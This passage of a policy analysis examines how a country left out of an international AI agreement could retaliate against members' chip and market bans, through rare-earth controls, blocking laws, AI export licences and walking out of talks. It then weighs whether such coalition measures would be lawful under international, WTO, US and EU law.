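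For the same reason, a coalition should expect its penalties to bring in fewer new members once they are in force. An AI agreement would announce its penalties in advance, so countries that would rather join than face them would already have joined. Lab A's host country would have known about the penalties and stayed out anyway.

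## How can an excluded country retaliate?

A host country that stays out of the agreement can respond to members' penalties by withholding goods they need, punishing companies that obey their sanctions, keeping its own AI at home, walking out of talks, or building its own versions of what they refuse to sell. China has done or threatened all of these since 2024, mostly in disputes with the United States alone. If it faced a coalition, China would have a bigger market to lose, but it would also have more governments to pressure, some much weaker than the United States.

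### Withholding goods

Rare earths are 17 metals used in phones, electric cars and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts its share at about 70%, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) at more than 90%.

In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals, including two that keep magnets working at high temperatures. Within weeks, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for several days for lack of magnets, and Suzuki stopped building one of its models in Japan. China still requires the licences.

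China expanded its export controls much further on 9 October 2025, ten days after the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. It added five more metals, some processing equipment and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad, so a German magnet maker would have needed a Chinese licence to export its magnets if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China would have reviewed licence requests connected with advanced chips case by case, so it could have slowed the factories that supply Nvidia. The United States has long controlled foreign-made chips in a similar way.

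Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks after China's announcement, he and Xi met in South Korea, and China suspended the October controls for a year. In return, the United States held off on the 100% tariff, cut an existing tariff on Chinese goods by ten percentage points, and suspended both its port fees on Chinese ships and its new rule on subsidiaries of listed companies.

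A threat to withhold metals got an export control lifted, at least temporarily. But the control was only a month old, and the limits on selling advanced chips to China stayed in place. China also gave up nothing it had held for long. A coalition might conclude that retaliation works best against new measures, before companies and officials have got used to them.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls, but only to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The wider trade truce expires the same day. China has also paused a separate ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it imposed in December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. That pause lasts until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension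 period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, noted that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed at the United States. The general licence requirements remain, so Beijing can tighten supplies again without writing a new law.

The members could try to find other suppliers, and China has anticipated that too. In June 2026 it forbade anyone in any country to supply ten American firms with Chinese goods with military uses (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*). Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build an American rare-earth industry. Japan has had longer to prepare. After China held back shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan paid for a new supply from Australia, but more than a decade later it still bought around 60% of its rare earths from China.

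### Picking on one member

Such pressure worked quickly on a smaller country, the Netherlands, in 2025. Wingtech, a Chinese company, owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that its chief executive was moving production out of Europe. Four days later China barred Nexperia's Chinese factories from exporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico. The minister suspended his order in November, citing progress in talks with China, but a Dutch court's separate decision to take control of Wingtech's voting rights stayed in force.

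China could retaliate against a coalition without punishing every member. It could cut off parts to Dutch or German factories until their governments asked the other members to relax the rules. This could work because any chip ban would depend on the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The members could agree in advance to respond together, as the European Union now can under a 2023 law against economic coercion. Before that law passed, China had held up Lithuania's exports and pressed multinationals to drop Lithuanian parts after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office there.

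### Contradictory orders

A blocking law forbids companies to obey another government's sanctions. Suppose a bank has offices in New York and Shanghai, and the United States orders it to freeze a Chinese customer's money. If it freezes the money, the customer can sue the Shanghai office and the Chinese government can fine it. If it releases the money, the US Treasury can fine the New York office or close its accounts. The bank will probably obey whichever government can hurt it more.

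The European Union passed the best-known blocking law in 1996, against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies to comply with the American laws it lists, lets them sue for losses those laws cause, and requires European courts to ignore American judgments based on those laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage it.

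When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to its list of foreign laws that European companies may not obey. Total and most other large European companies left Iran anyway. Deutsche Telekom, which earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's branch in Hamburg. The bank sued, and in 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that if the evidence suggested a company was obeying American sanctions, the company had to prove that it had another reason for ending the contract. But the court also told German judges to consider how much the company would lose by keeping the customer.

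France, Germany and Britain also set up a company called INSTEX so that firms could trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods in 2020, and closed in 2023.

The difference in penalties explains much of this. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for breaking the blocking law, whereas BNP Paribas paid the United States almost $9bn. Even if the cloud firm with $2bn at stake in member countries were sure to be fined €500,000 for evicting Lab A, its threshold for doing so would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.53%.

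### China's version

China has strengthened its legal tools against foreign sanctions. Its 2021 Blocking Rules let the Ministry of Commerce forbid compliance with a foreign measure. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year lets a Chinese company sue anyone who harms it by carrying out foreign sanctions. In April 2026 the government added a regulation that lets it put foreigners who promote or carry out such measures on a Malicious Entity List. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) lists frozen assets, deportation, fines and a ban on trade with China among the possible consequences. These can also apply to companies that a listed person controls. The South China Morning Post reported that the European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of the regulation's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion".

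Suppose the cloud firm also earned $1bn a year in China and thought evicting Lab A carried a 10% chance of losing that business. It would then evict Lab A only if it saw at least a 7.5% chance that the members would punish it for not doing so, up from 2.5%. If it were sure to lose the Chinese business, it would keep Lab A unless it thought punishment by the members was more likely than not.

The ministry first used the Blocking Rules on 2 May 2026, when it told Chinese companies and citizens to ignore the American sanctions on five refineries that had bought Iranian oil. But at about the same time, China's bank regulator told the largest banks to stop making new loans to those refineries and not to call in existing ones, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. China's big state banks have often complied quietly with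 American sanctions to keep their access to dollars. Beijing instead sent Iranian business through the small Bank of Kunlun, which had little to lose once the United States had sanctioned it.

Beijing therefore seems to want both a blocking law that serves as a public threat and a safe route for its largest banks. If a coalition's penalties threatened China's state banks, those banks might drop Lab A even if the Ministry of Commerce ordered them not to. Beijing's order against the refinery sanctions may still have had some diplomatic effect, since Trump reportedly considered lifting them after he visited Beijing that month.

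An excluded country could let its companies sue foreign banks that block payments under the members' sanctions. Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40m through two American banks in 2023 to pay for oil. The money never arrived, and the US Treasury later sanctioned the seller as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In early 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the $40m plus interest. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases but have not decided them. If Haiyue wins, a bank that froze a payment on the members' orders could have to repay the sender from its own funds.

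China can also withhold the evidence that sanctions depend on. Another regulation of April 2026 restricts research into supply chains inside China, and in May the government forbade anyone there to help an EU inquiry into Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. That inquiry concerned subsidies, not sanctions. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, a server maker is expected to find out who owns its customers' customers, and seeking that information in Beijing may now be risky.

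### Keeping its own AI at home

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to control exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Announcement No. 48 would ban some of these exports, including AI that writes malicious code and models trained on what China classes as "core data", and require licences for the rest.

A large model's core technology, which includes its weights, source code and design, would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

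| Test | Which Chinese models it would cover |
|---|---|
| Training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP | none released by 20 October; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least two trillion parameters | four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten | unclear, because rankings differ |

These estimates come from ChinaTalk (2026). The second test matters most for now. Chinese developers short of chips often build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each question, so these models need far less computing to train than their size suggests. The third test is the vaguest. It would cover a model that ranked in the top ten for training efficiency or usage, even if it was not especially capable.

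The draft would leave a lot of trade unrestricted. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through an app, a website or an API. Already published weights would be exempt, so anyone could keep running K3. But a developer that installed an unpublished model in an American company's data centre would need a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ministry also promises automatic approval for some exports, including open-source releases and models that Chinese firms run in their own data centres abroad. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought it unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

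The licences are not yet law. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal. But since 16 October companies have had to register with the ministry before they sell listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. This also applies to deals they had begun but not finished by then.

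ChinaTalk traces the last of these triggers to Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities forced the parties to undo the sale. Members of an AI agreement might want a similar rule that requires developers to get permission before moving weights and source code abroad. A developer that left for the small island without permission would then have to leave them behind or break the law.

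### Retaliation or security policy?

The main evidence that Announcement 48 was retaliation is its timing. In July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreigners' access to its models in response to American threats. The announcement came three months later, in the same week as new controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers. It would add AI to a list that ChinaTalk describes as a toolbox of technologies that give China leverage because other countries depend on them. The announcement can't have been a response to the American sanctions over Google's stolen secrets, which came three days after it.

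Chinese officials describe the proposed revision of their export controls as routine, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that it was not directed at any country. The text partly supports this. An item on translating minority languages has no obvious connection with the United States, and the ministry said it had drawn on international practice. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold matches one in Biden's 2023 executive order and a California law. A government that wanted to hurt American companies would also have had little reason to exempt APIs and published weights, which most of them use.

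The two readings are compatible. The draft looks like security policy, but a licence system lets officials approve a sale to Brazil and refuse the same sale to the United States, so China could use it as a sanction without changing the text.

If coalition members had already banned the host country's models, neither side would lose anything further if the host withheld them. The threat is more useful against members that deny the host chips but still buy its cheap AI. Shivam's report describes the uncertainty for Indian firms that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. The threat could also backfire on everyone, because a developer that expects a licensing requirement has a reason to publish its weights first.

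### Walking out of the talks

Members of an AI agreement would want an excluded country to join eventually, or at least to warn them when something went wrong, and it can retaliate by refusing to discuss either. In late July 2026, after the United States accused Moonshot of copying an American model and threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". It promised countermeasures to any action that caused "substantive harm", according to The Indian Express. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Reuters that retaliation could sink both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit, depending on how many companies the United States punished and how.

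The United States held back from sanctioning Moonshot, and in September the two governments agreed to set up the dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. That doesn't refute Triolo, who warned about sanctions rather than threats.

October was a better test because Washington acted that month. It ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and sanctioned the start-up and its backers over Google's secrets. China's commerce ministry protested against both but, in the same statement, urged the United States to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On 17 November, a day after the new limits on rented chips, the ministry again threatened countermeasures. Two days later Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting.

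Alicia Garcia Herrero of Natixis attributed Beijing's restraint to divisions in Trump's government. She thought Xi saw Trump himself as his best protection against further controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She also said Beijing needed to hold off on reimposing its rare-earth controls, because reimposing them would wreck the truce.

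Sanctions have so far not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI safety, though the talks have produced little that either government would miss. A coalition shouldn't assume that China would keep talking under its sanctions too. Xi could hope that a friendly president would relax the American rules, but no single leader could relax an agreement that twenty governments had signed. China might see less point in continuing the talks, unless the members offered to drop the penalties when it joined.

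### Who pays?

Some of the cost of trade restrictions falls on members before anyone retaliates. In May 2025 Nvidia said that a new licence requirement for the H20, a chip it had designed for China, had stopped $2.5bn of sales in one quarter and would cost it about $8bn in the next. Companies that build data centres lose too. Shares in two Malaysian contractors, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by nearly 20% the day after the United States announced its November rule, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Investors had committed 385.7bn ringgit to Malaysian data centres since 2021.

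Customers pay for a market ban through higher prices. If a ban stopped $570m of Lab A's business sales, and the permitted models cost twice as much, those customers would pay an extra $570m a year for the same work, which is as much as the lab would lose. Most of the money would go to the members' own AI companies, so a member government might not mind the increase much, but customers such as hospitals would.

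Retaliation harms people with no part in the dispute. Chip makers and AI companies would at least have known that the agreement concerned them, but a carmaker that runs out of magnets has nothing to do with Lab A. Its workers and local politicians would still have a strong reason to want the sanctions lifted.

An excluded country can also develop its own substitutes, which is the slowest response but may hurt members the most. The longer Chinese buyers go without Nvidia's chips, the more reason they have to use Huawei's, and they may not come back once their engineers have rewritten their software. Chatham House argues that US allies are becoming wary too, because Washington keeps changing its export policy and they don't want to depend on AI systems that it controls. A coalition whose rules changed with each election would push its own members to build substitutes.

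### What each kind of host could do

A small island couldn't hurt the members by withholding exports, because they could buy the same goods elsewhere. It could pass a blocking law, but few multinationals earn enough there to be swayed by it. When the United States put Singapore on its list of risky destinations in November, even that rich country responded by asking American officials how its legitimate companies could keep getting chips.

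The island's police can reach Lab A's data centre, so the government could threaten to seize the chips if the landlord evicted the lab. If the chips would sell second-hand for $15,000 each, 20,000 of them are worth $300m. Under that threat, the landlord would stand to lose $350m by obeying the members, and its threshold would rise from 2.5% to 17.5%. The government could make the threat only once, because no other company would put chips there afterwards.

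A Gulf monarchy could refuse to invest more in the members' AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, already owns part of OpenAI. The monarchy could also withhold oil, as Arab producers did in October 1973, when they stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands over their support for Israel. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. But other oil was rerouted to both countries, and every importer paid the higher price. A Gulf state today would also hesitate to anger governments that sell it weapons.

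China can do nearly everything described here. If the United States stayed out of the agreement, it could do more, because it could withhold dollars as well as goods. Its recent record suggests it would retaliate. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, which fell mostly on American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August, he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against any country that kept such taxes or regulated American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. A ban on American AI would affect the same companies, and the agreement's members would need American chips to build replacements for American AI.

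## Would these measures be lawful?

General international law lets a country refuse to trade with another, so most of the measures against Lab A would be lawful by default. The legal obstacles are promises governments have already made, above all in the World Trade Organization (WTO), and limits in their own constitutions and statutes. No court has ruled on a trade ban against AI developers outside an agreement, so lawyers have to argue from cases about other products and services, such as shrimp, steel and gambling.

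### Countries that never signed

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a country without its consent. The country must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. This is settled law, and it follows from the independence of states. The agreement's ceiling on training runs would therefore not bind Lab A's host country.

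A treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law, meaning that states generally follow it and believe they have a legal duty to do so. A limit that some governments had just adopted over the objections of others would fall far short of that standard.

Refusing to sell chips to Lab A imposes no duty on anyone. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 1986, when it held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But the court also held that the embargo breached a treaty of friendship and commerce that the two countries had signed in 1956.

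Each member would therefore have to check its own treaties with Lab A's host. Recent trade agreements often protect data flows across borders and stop governments from demanding source code as a condition of market access, according to *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023). Those commitments have exceptions for aims such as consumer protection. A member that wanted to inspect Lab A's code before admitting its model might need to rely on such an exception.

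The UN Charter bans military strikes except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and most governments don't accept self-defence as a justification for attacking a threat that isn't yet imminent. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a country signed it because of an unlawful threat of force. Trade pressure doesn't void a treaty, so if the host country joined to end a chip ban, its signature would be valid.

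### Which foreign conduct may a state regulate?

A state needs a real connection to whatever it regulates. The usual connections are that the conduct happened on its territory, was carried out by its nationals, or threatened its security. For a few crimes, such as genocide, any state may prosecute.

*Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert 2020) applies these grounds to American practice. It treats measures that shut a foreign company out of American banks, markets or government contracts as presumptively lawful, even if the company's offence took place abroad, because foreigners have no general right to any of these. Since 1948, Arab states have boycotted firms that deal with Israel. The United States passed laws to counter the boycott but has not called it a breach of international law.

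Fines and prison sentences are much more doubtful. The United States has justified them by pointing to American ownership of a foreign company, American parts in a product, or a payment that passed through New York. Ruys and Ryngaert find all of these too weak:

- A company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated, not on who owns it.
- Goods have no nationality, so they lose their legal link to the United States once another country has imported them.
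- A dollar payment between two foreign firms is still essentially a foreign transaction.

This argument comes from scholars, though it is well supported. In 1982 the European Community objected when the United States tried to stop European firms from re-exporting American parts for a Soviet gas pipeline, and President Reagan lifted the measure that year. But governments have protested less about fines on banks. When the United States fined BNP Paribas, the French president complained mainly about the size of the penalty. The EU's blocking law treats such penalties as unlawful, but not every European official agrees.

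If Ruys and Ryngaert are right, members could close the dollar account of Lab A's landlord but could not lawfully fine it for renting out the building. The legal basis for American control over chips made in Taiwan with American tools looks weaker still, since those chips may never have been in the United States. Members would do better to sell chips only to landlords that promise not to serve Lab A, because those landlords would have agreed to the restriction.

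Members might also claim to be protecting their security. Ruys and Ryngaert doubt that Iran or Cuba posed an objective threat to the United States that would justify secondary sanctions. Members would have a stronger case against a lab if they could prove it was close to building superintelligence, though they would still have to explain why its landlord was a threat. Preventing evasion is a newer and narrower ground that covers artificial arrangements. It could apply if Lab A's founders registered the company on the island but ran it from a member country, but it wouldn't apply to an ordinary lease.

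### Equal treatment and import bans

The WTO has 166 members, including China, the United States and the EU. Its treaty on goods, the GATT, requires each member to treat every other member's products as well as it treats those of any country. Apart from taxes and duties, the GATT also bans most limits on imports and exports, including refusals to license a sale. The WTO's treaty on services, the GATS, has a similar rule of equal treatment between countries, but it requires governments to open their markets to foreign services only in the sectors they have listed.

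A system that lets members of the AI agreement buy chips and refuses non-members would breach these rules on its face, so the members would need an exception. Aaronson (2025) similarly says in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that existing controls on AI chips could violate the norm of non-discrimination.

The GATT and the GATS both have an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, and the GATS also has one for measures necessary to maintain public order. To qualify, a measure must also not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions or serve as disguised protectionism.

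The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from drowning in nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the ban, partly because the United States had insisted on its own method of protecting turtles and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries. The United States then made the rules more flexible and tried to negotiate with the rest. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban, although the talks had not produced an agreement.

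Trager's plan to certify whole countries resembles the American ban of 1998. The plan would be easier to defend if a country could qualify with equally safe rules of its own. O'Keefe's plan would need less justification because it would test each model wherever it came from. A government challenging an import ban would probably quote MIRI's suggestion that the ban would also protect members' companies from cheaper rivals, as evidence of protectionism.

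### The limits of the security exception

The GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain cases, including trade that supplies a military establishment, even indirectly, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS has a close equivalent. The United States says each government decides for itself whether the exception applies.

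WTO panels have disagreed about how to apply the security exception in trade rules. In 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian limits on goods in transit, a panel held that it could judge whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, the danger of it, or a serious crisis around a state, and said that political or economic differences alone were not enough. It also required the government to act in good faith and its measure to have a plausible connection to the security interest it claims to protect. The panel found that Russia had met these conditions.

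In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency. The panel found that this excused Saudi measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring local lawyers, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the US defence of President Trump's 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs because they found that worldwide overproduction of metal was not a grave enough emergency.

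### The rules applied to Lab A

A ban on selling chips to Lab A's host would be an export restriction, and the members would have to show that it was necessary. They could make a fair case for restricting the chips that train large models, but a much weaker one for the MIRI draft's limits on ordinary processors. If the host offered to let inspectors into Lab A's data centre and the members still refused to sell, the ban would look arbitrary. The military exception fits a ban on sales to China better than a ban on sales to an island whose only AI company makes a chatbot.

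The closest precedent for a ban on Lab A's online service is Antigua's WTO complaint against American laws that kept out its gambling websites. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that a total ban in a sector the United States had opened was equivalent to a quota of zero. It accepted that the laws protected public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American firms taking bets on horse races. The United States and the EU have both opened their markets to foreign computer services, and a panel would probably count a chatbot as one, though none has decided this. Members could defend the ban if they imposed the same limits on their own developers, but it would be hard to defend if a member's own companies were selling models trained in the same way.

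If members penalized a third country's cloud firm, the complaint would come from the firm's home government, which might be on good terms with them. The European Community brought a case of this type in 1996, over American penalties for doing business in Cuba, but suspended it after Washington agreed not to enforce them against Europeans. Ruys and Ryngaert therefore regard the question as largely untested. Under the Russian and Saudi rulings, members could plausibly connect cutting off the firm's chip supply with stopping the training it hosts, but would find it harder to make that connection for a penalty on the company that cleans its offices.

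### Winning a case without an appeals court

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the ruling without legal force. The United States did this with the steel decisions. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, but even if China won, the United States could do the same with that ruling.

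Some governments, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. A Chinese complaint against the Netherlands could therefore end in a binding decision, while the same complaint against the United States probably would not. Members of a coalition would take unequal legal risks for the same policy.

Even a working dispute system would be slow to help Lab A. Only governments can bring cases, and a government that wins is normally entitled to have the measure withdrawn, but not to compensation for past losses. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner may restrict trade in return. Arbitrators let Antigua restrict up to $21m of trade a year with the United States, which was too little to threaten it, and an island hosting Lab A would have about as much leverage.

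### American sanctions and published weights

The president imposes most American sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Since 1988 Congress has barred him from using it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to every format and medium. The exemption's examples include films, compact discs and news feeds.

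In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's order against TikTok, reasoning partly that this exemption covered the videos and messages its users exchange. Biden withdrew the order before any appeals court ruled on that question.

It is unclear whether the exemption covers published model weights. Like a digital book, a file of weights is finished, available to everyone and transmitted electronically, but people run it rather than read it. The Justice Department's 2025 rule on sales of Americans' personal data limits the exemption to expressive material and leaves out technical or functional data. That interpretation would probably exclude weights. In 2024 the Commerce Department used powers based on the 1977 act to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. A court would not have to follow either precedent.

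The exemption would help Lab A less with its hosted service, because Treasury rules generally exclude material that doesn't fully exist when the deal is made, and a chatbot generates its answer after the customer asks. The exemption also wouldn't protect Lab A's bank accounts or chip supply.

Congress can go further than the president. In 2024 it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

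### Free speech

Lab A would have no claim under the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Its American users might have one, because in 1965 the Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them.

Appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. No court has settled whether model weights are speech. If they are, the government would probably have to show that a ban served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

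The TikTok decision would help the government less than it seems, because the justices relied on the app's collection of data from 170 million Americans. Model weights running on an American company's own computer need not send any data to the developer. The government would therefore have to prove that the model was dangerous, and the refusal of the developer's host country to sign a treaty would be weak evidence of that.

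### The dispute over rented computing power

Export law was written for items that move between countries, so the Commerce Department used to treat rented computing power as outside it. The department supported the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill that would bring remote use under export controls, but it issued its November rule when the Senate had not passed the bill. This is one reason the law firm WilmerHale doubts that the department had the authority to issue the rule.

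The department has a reasonable answer for part of it. Tan wrote in May that the department could already attach conditions to chips when they leave the country. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) report that most of the experts they convened thought this "quite doable" for data centres abroad. The 2018 export law also covers a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, and the department relies on this to regulate data centres that already have their chips. The objection is that when a data centre takes on a new tenant, the data centre is still the user, so the end user has not changed.

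Chips inside the United States are the harder case, because nothing is exported. Tan thinks the department has few tools there. The bill would give it more by redefining exports, and would set civil and criminal penalties for providers at home and abroad. Its supporters in the House call it a clarification of existing law, which lets them avoid conceding that the department has lacked this power.

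The legal doubts may matter less in practice. Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary court review of regulations, and a data-centre company that wants Nvidia's next chips has little reason to sue the department that licenses them. But courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, so a company that did get a hearing would have a real chance of winning. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

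### The European Union

The EU has separate legal bases for sanctions, trade and its internal market, and the basis used for a measure determines who can block it. Sanctions on Lab A would need unanimity among EU governments. Export controls fall under trade policy, and the AI Act rests mainly on the power to regulate the internal market. Laws in both of these areas need the European Parliament's approval and a qualified majority of governments, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the population. A single government could therefore block sanctions on Lab A but not a law requiring safety tests for every model.

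In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld sanctions that banned the Russian channel RT from television and the internet, rejecting RT France's free-speech claim. The judges relied on RT's support for the invasion of Ukraine, so the ruling would be of limited help in defending a ban on a foreign chatbot with no connection to a war.

### What drafting could fix

Members could settle the dispute about jurisdiction among themselves by agreeing in advance which penalties each may impose on the others' companies. The 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials does something similar by requiring each party to establish jurisdiction over bribery that takes place even partly on its territory. Ruys and Ryngaert suggest that such a treaty may validate jurisdiction that rests on a weak connection to the state claiming it. A non-member could still object on behalf of its own companies.

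Members could also promise not to sue one another at the WTO over the agreement's measures. The Appellate Body has doubted that governments can give up WTO rights in a side agreement, but members would probably keep the promise for political reasons. The promise could not remove the WTO rights of countries outside the agreement. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets some parties to a treaty change it between themselves only if the others keep their rights, and Article 30 leaves the older treaty in force between a country that signed both treaties and one that signed only the older one.

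To ban trade with countries outside the agreement, its members would need a WTO waiver. A waiver formally requires the approval of three-quarters of WTO members, or 125 governments, but in practice the WTO decides by consensus. The Kimberley Process is a good precedent. Its participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, to keep rebel groups from selling them. The WTO granted a waiver for this ban in 2003 and has since renewed it. But few governments had an interest in protecting that trade, and China would be very unlikely to agree to a waiver for a chip ban against itself.

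A binding UN Security Council resolution would oblige every UN member to enforce the measures, even where other treaties conflict, because the Charter prevails over them. The resolution could cover Lab A if the lab worked from the small island, but if the host were China or the United States, that country would veto it.

Countries would need to pass their own laws to address domestic legal limits on these measures. An agreement signed by the president alone could not repeal the exemption for informational materials, and no treaty can override the First Amendment. The agreement could require each country to pass the necessary laws before its membership takes effect, as Trager's stronger version does for trade restrictions. For the United States, that would mean persuading Congress to settle the question of rented chips before its membership took effect.
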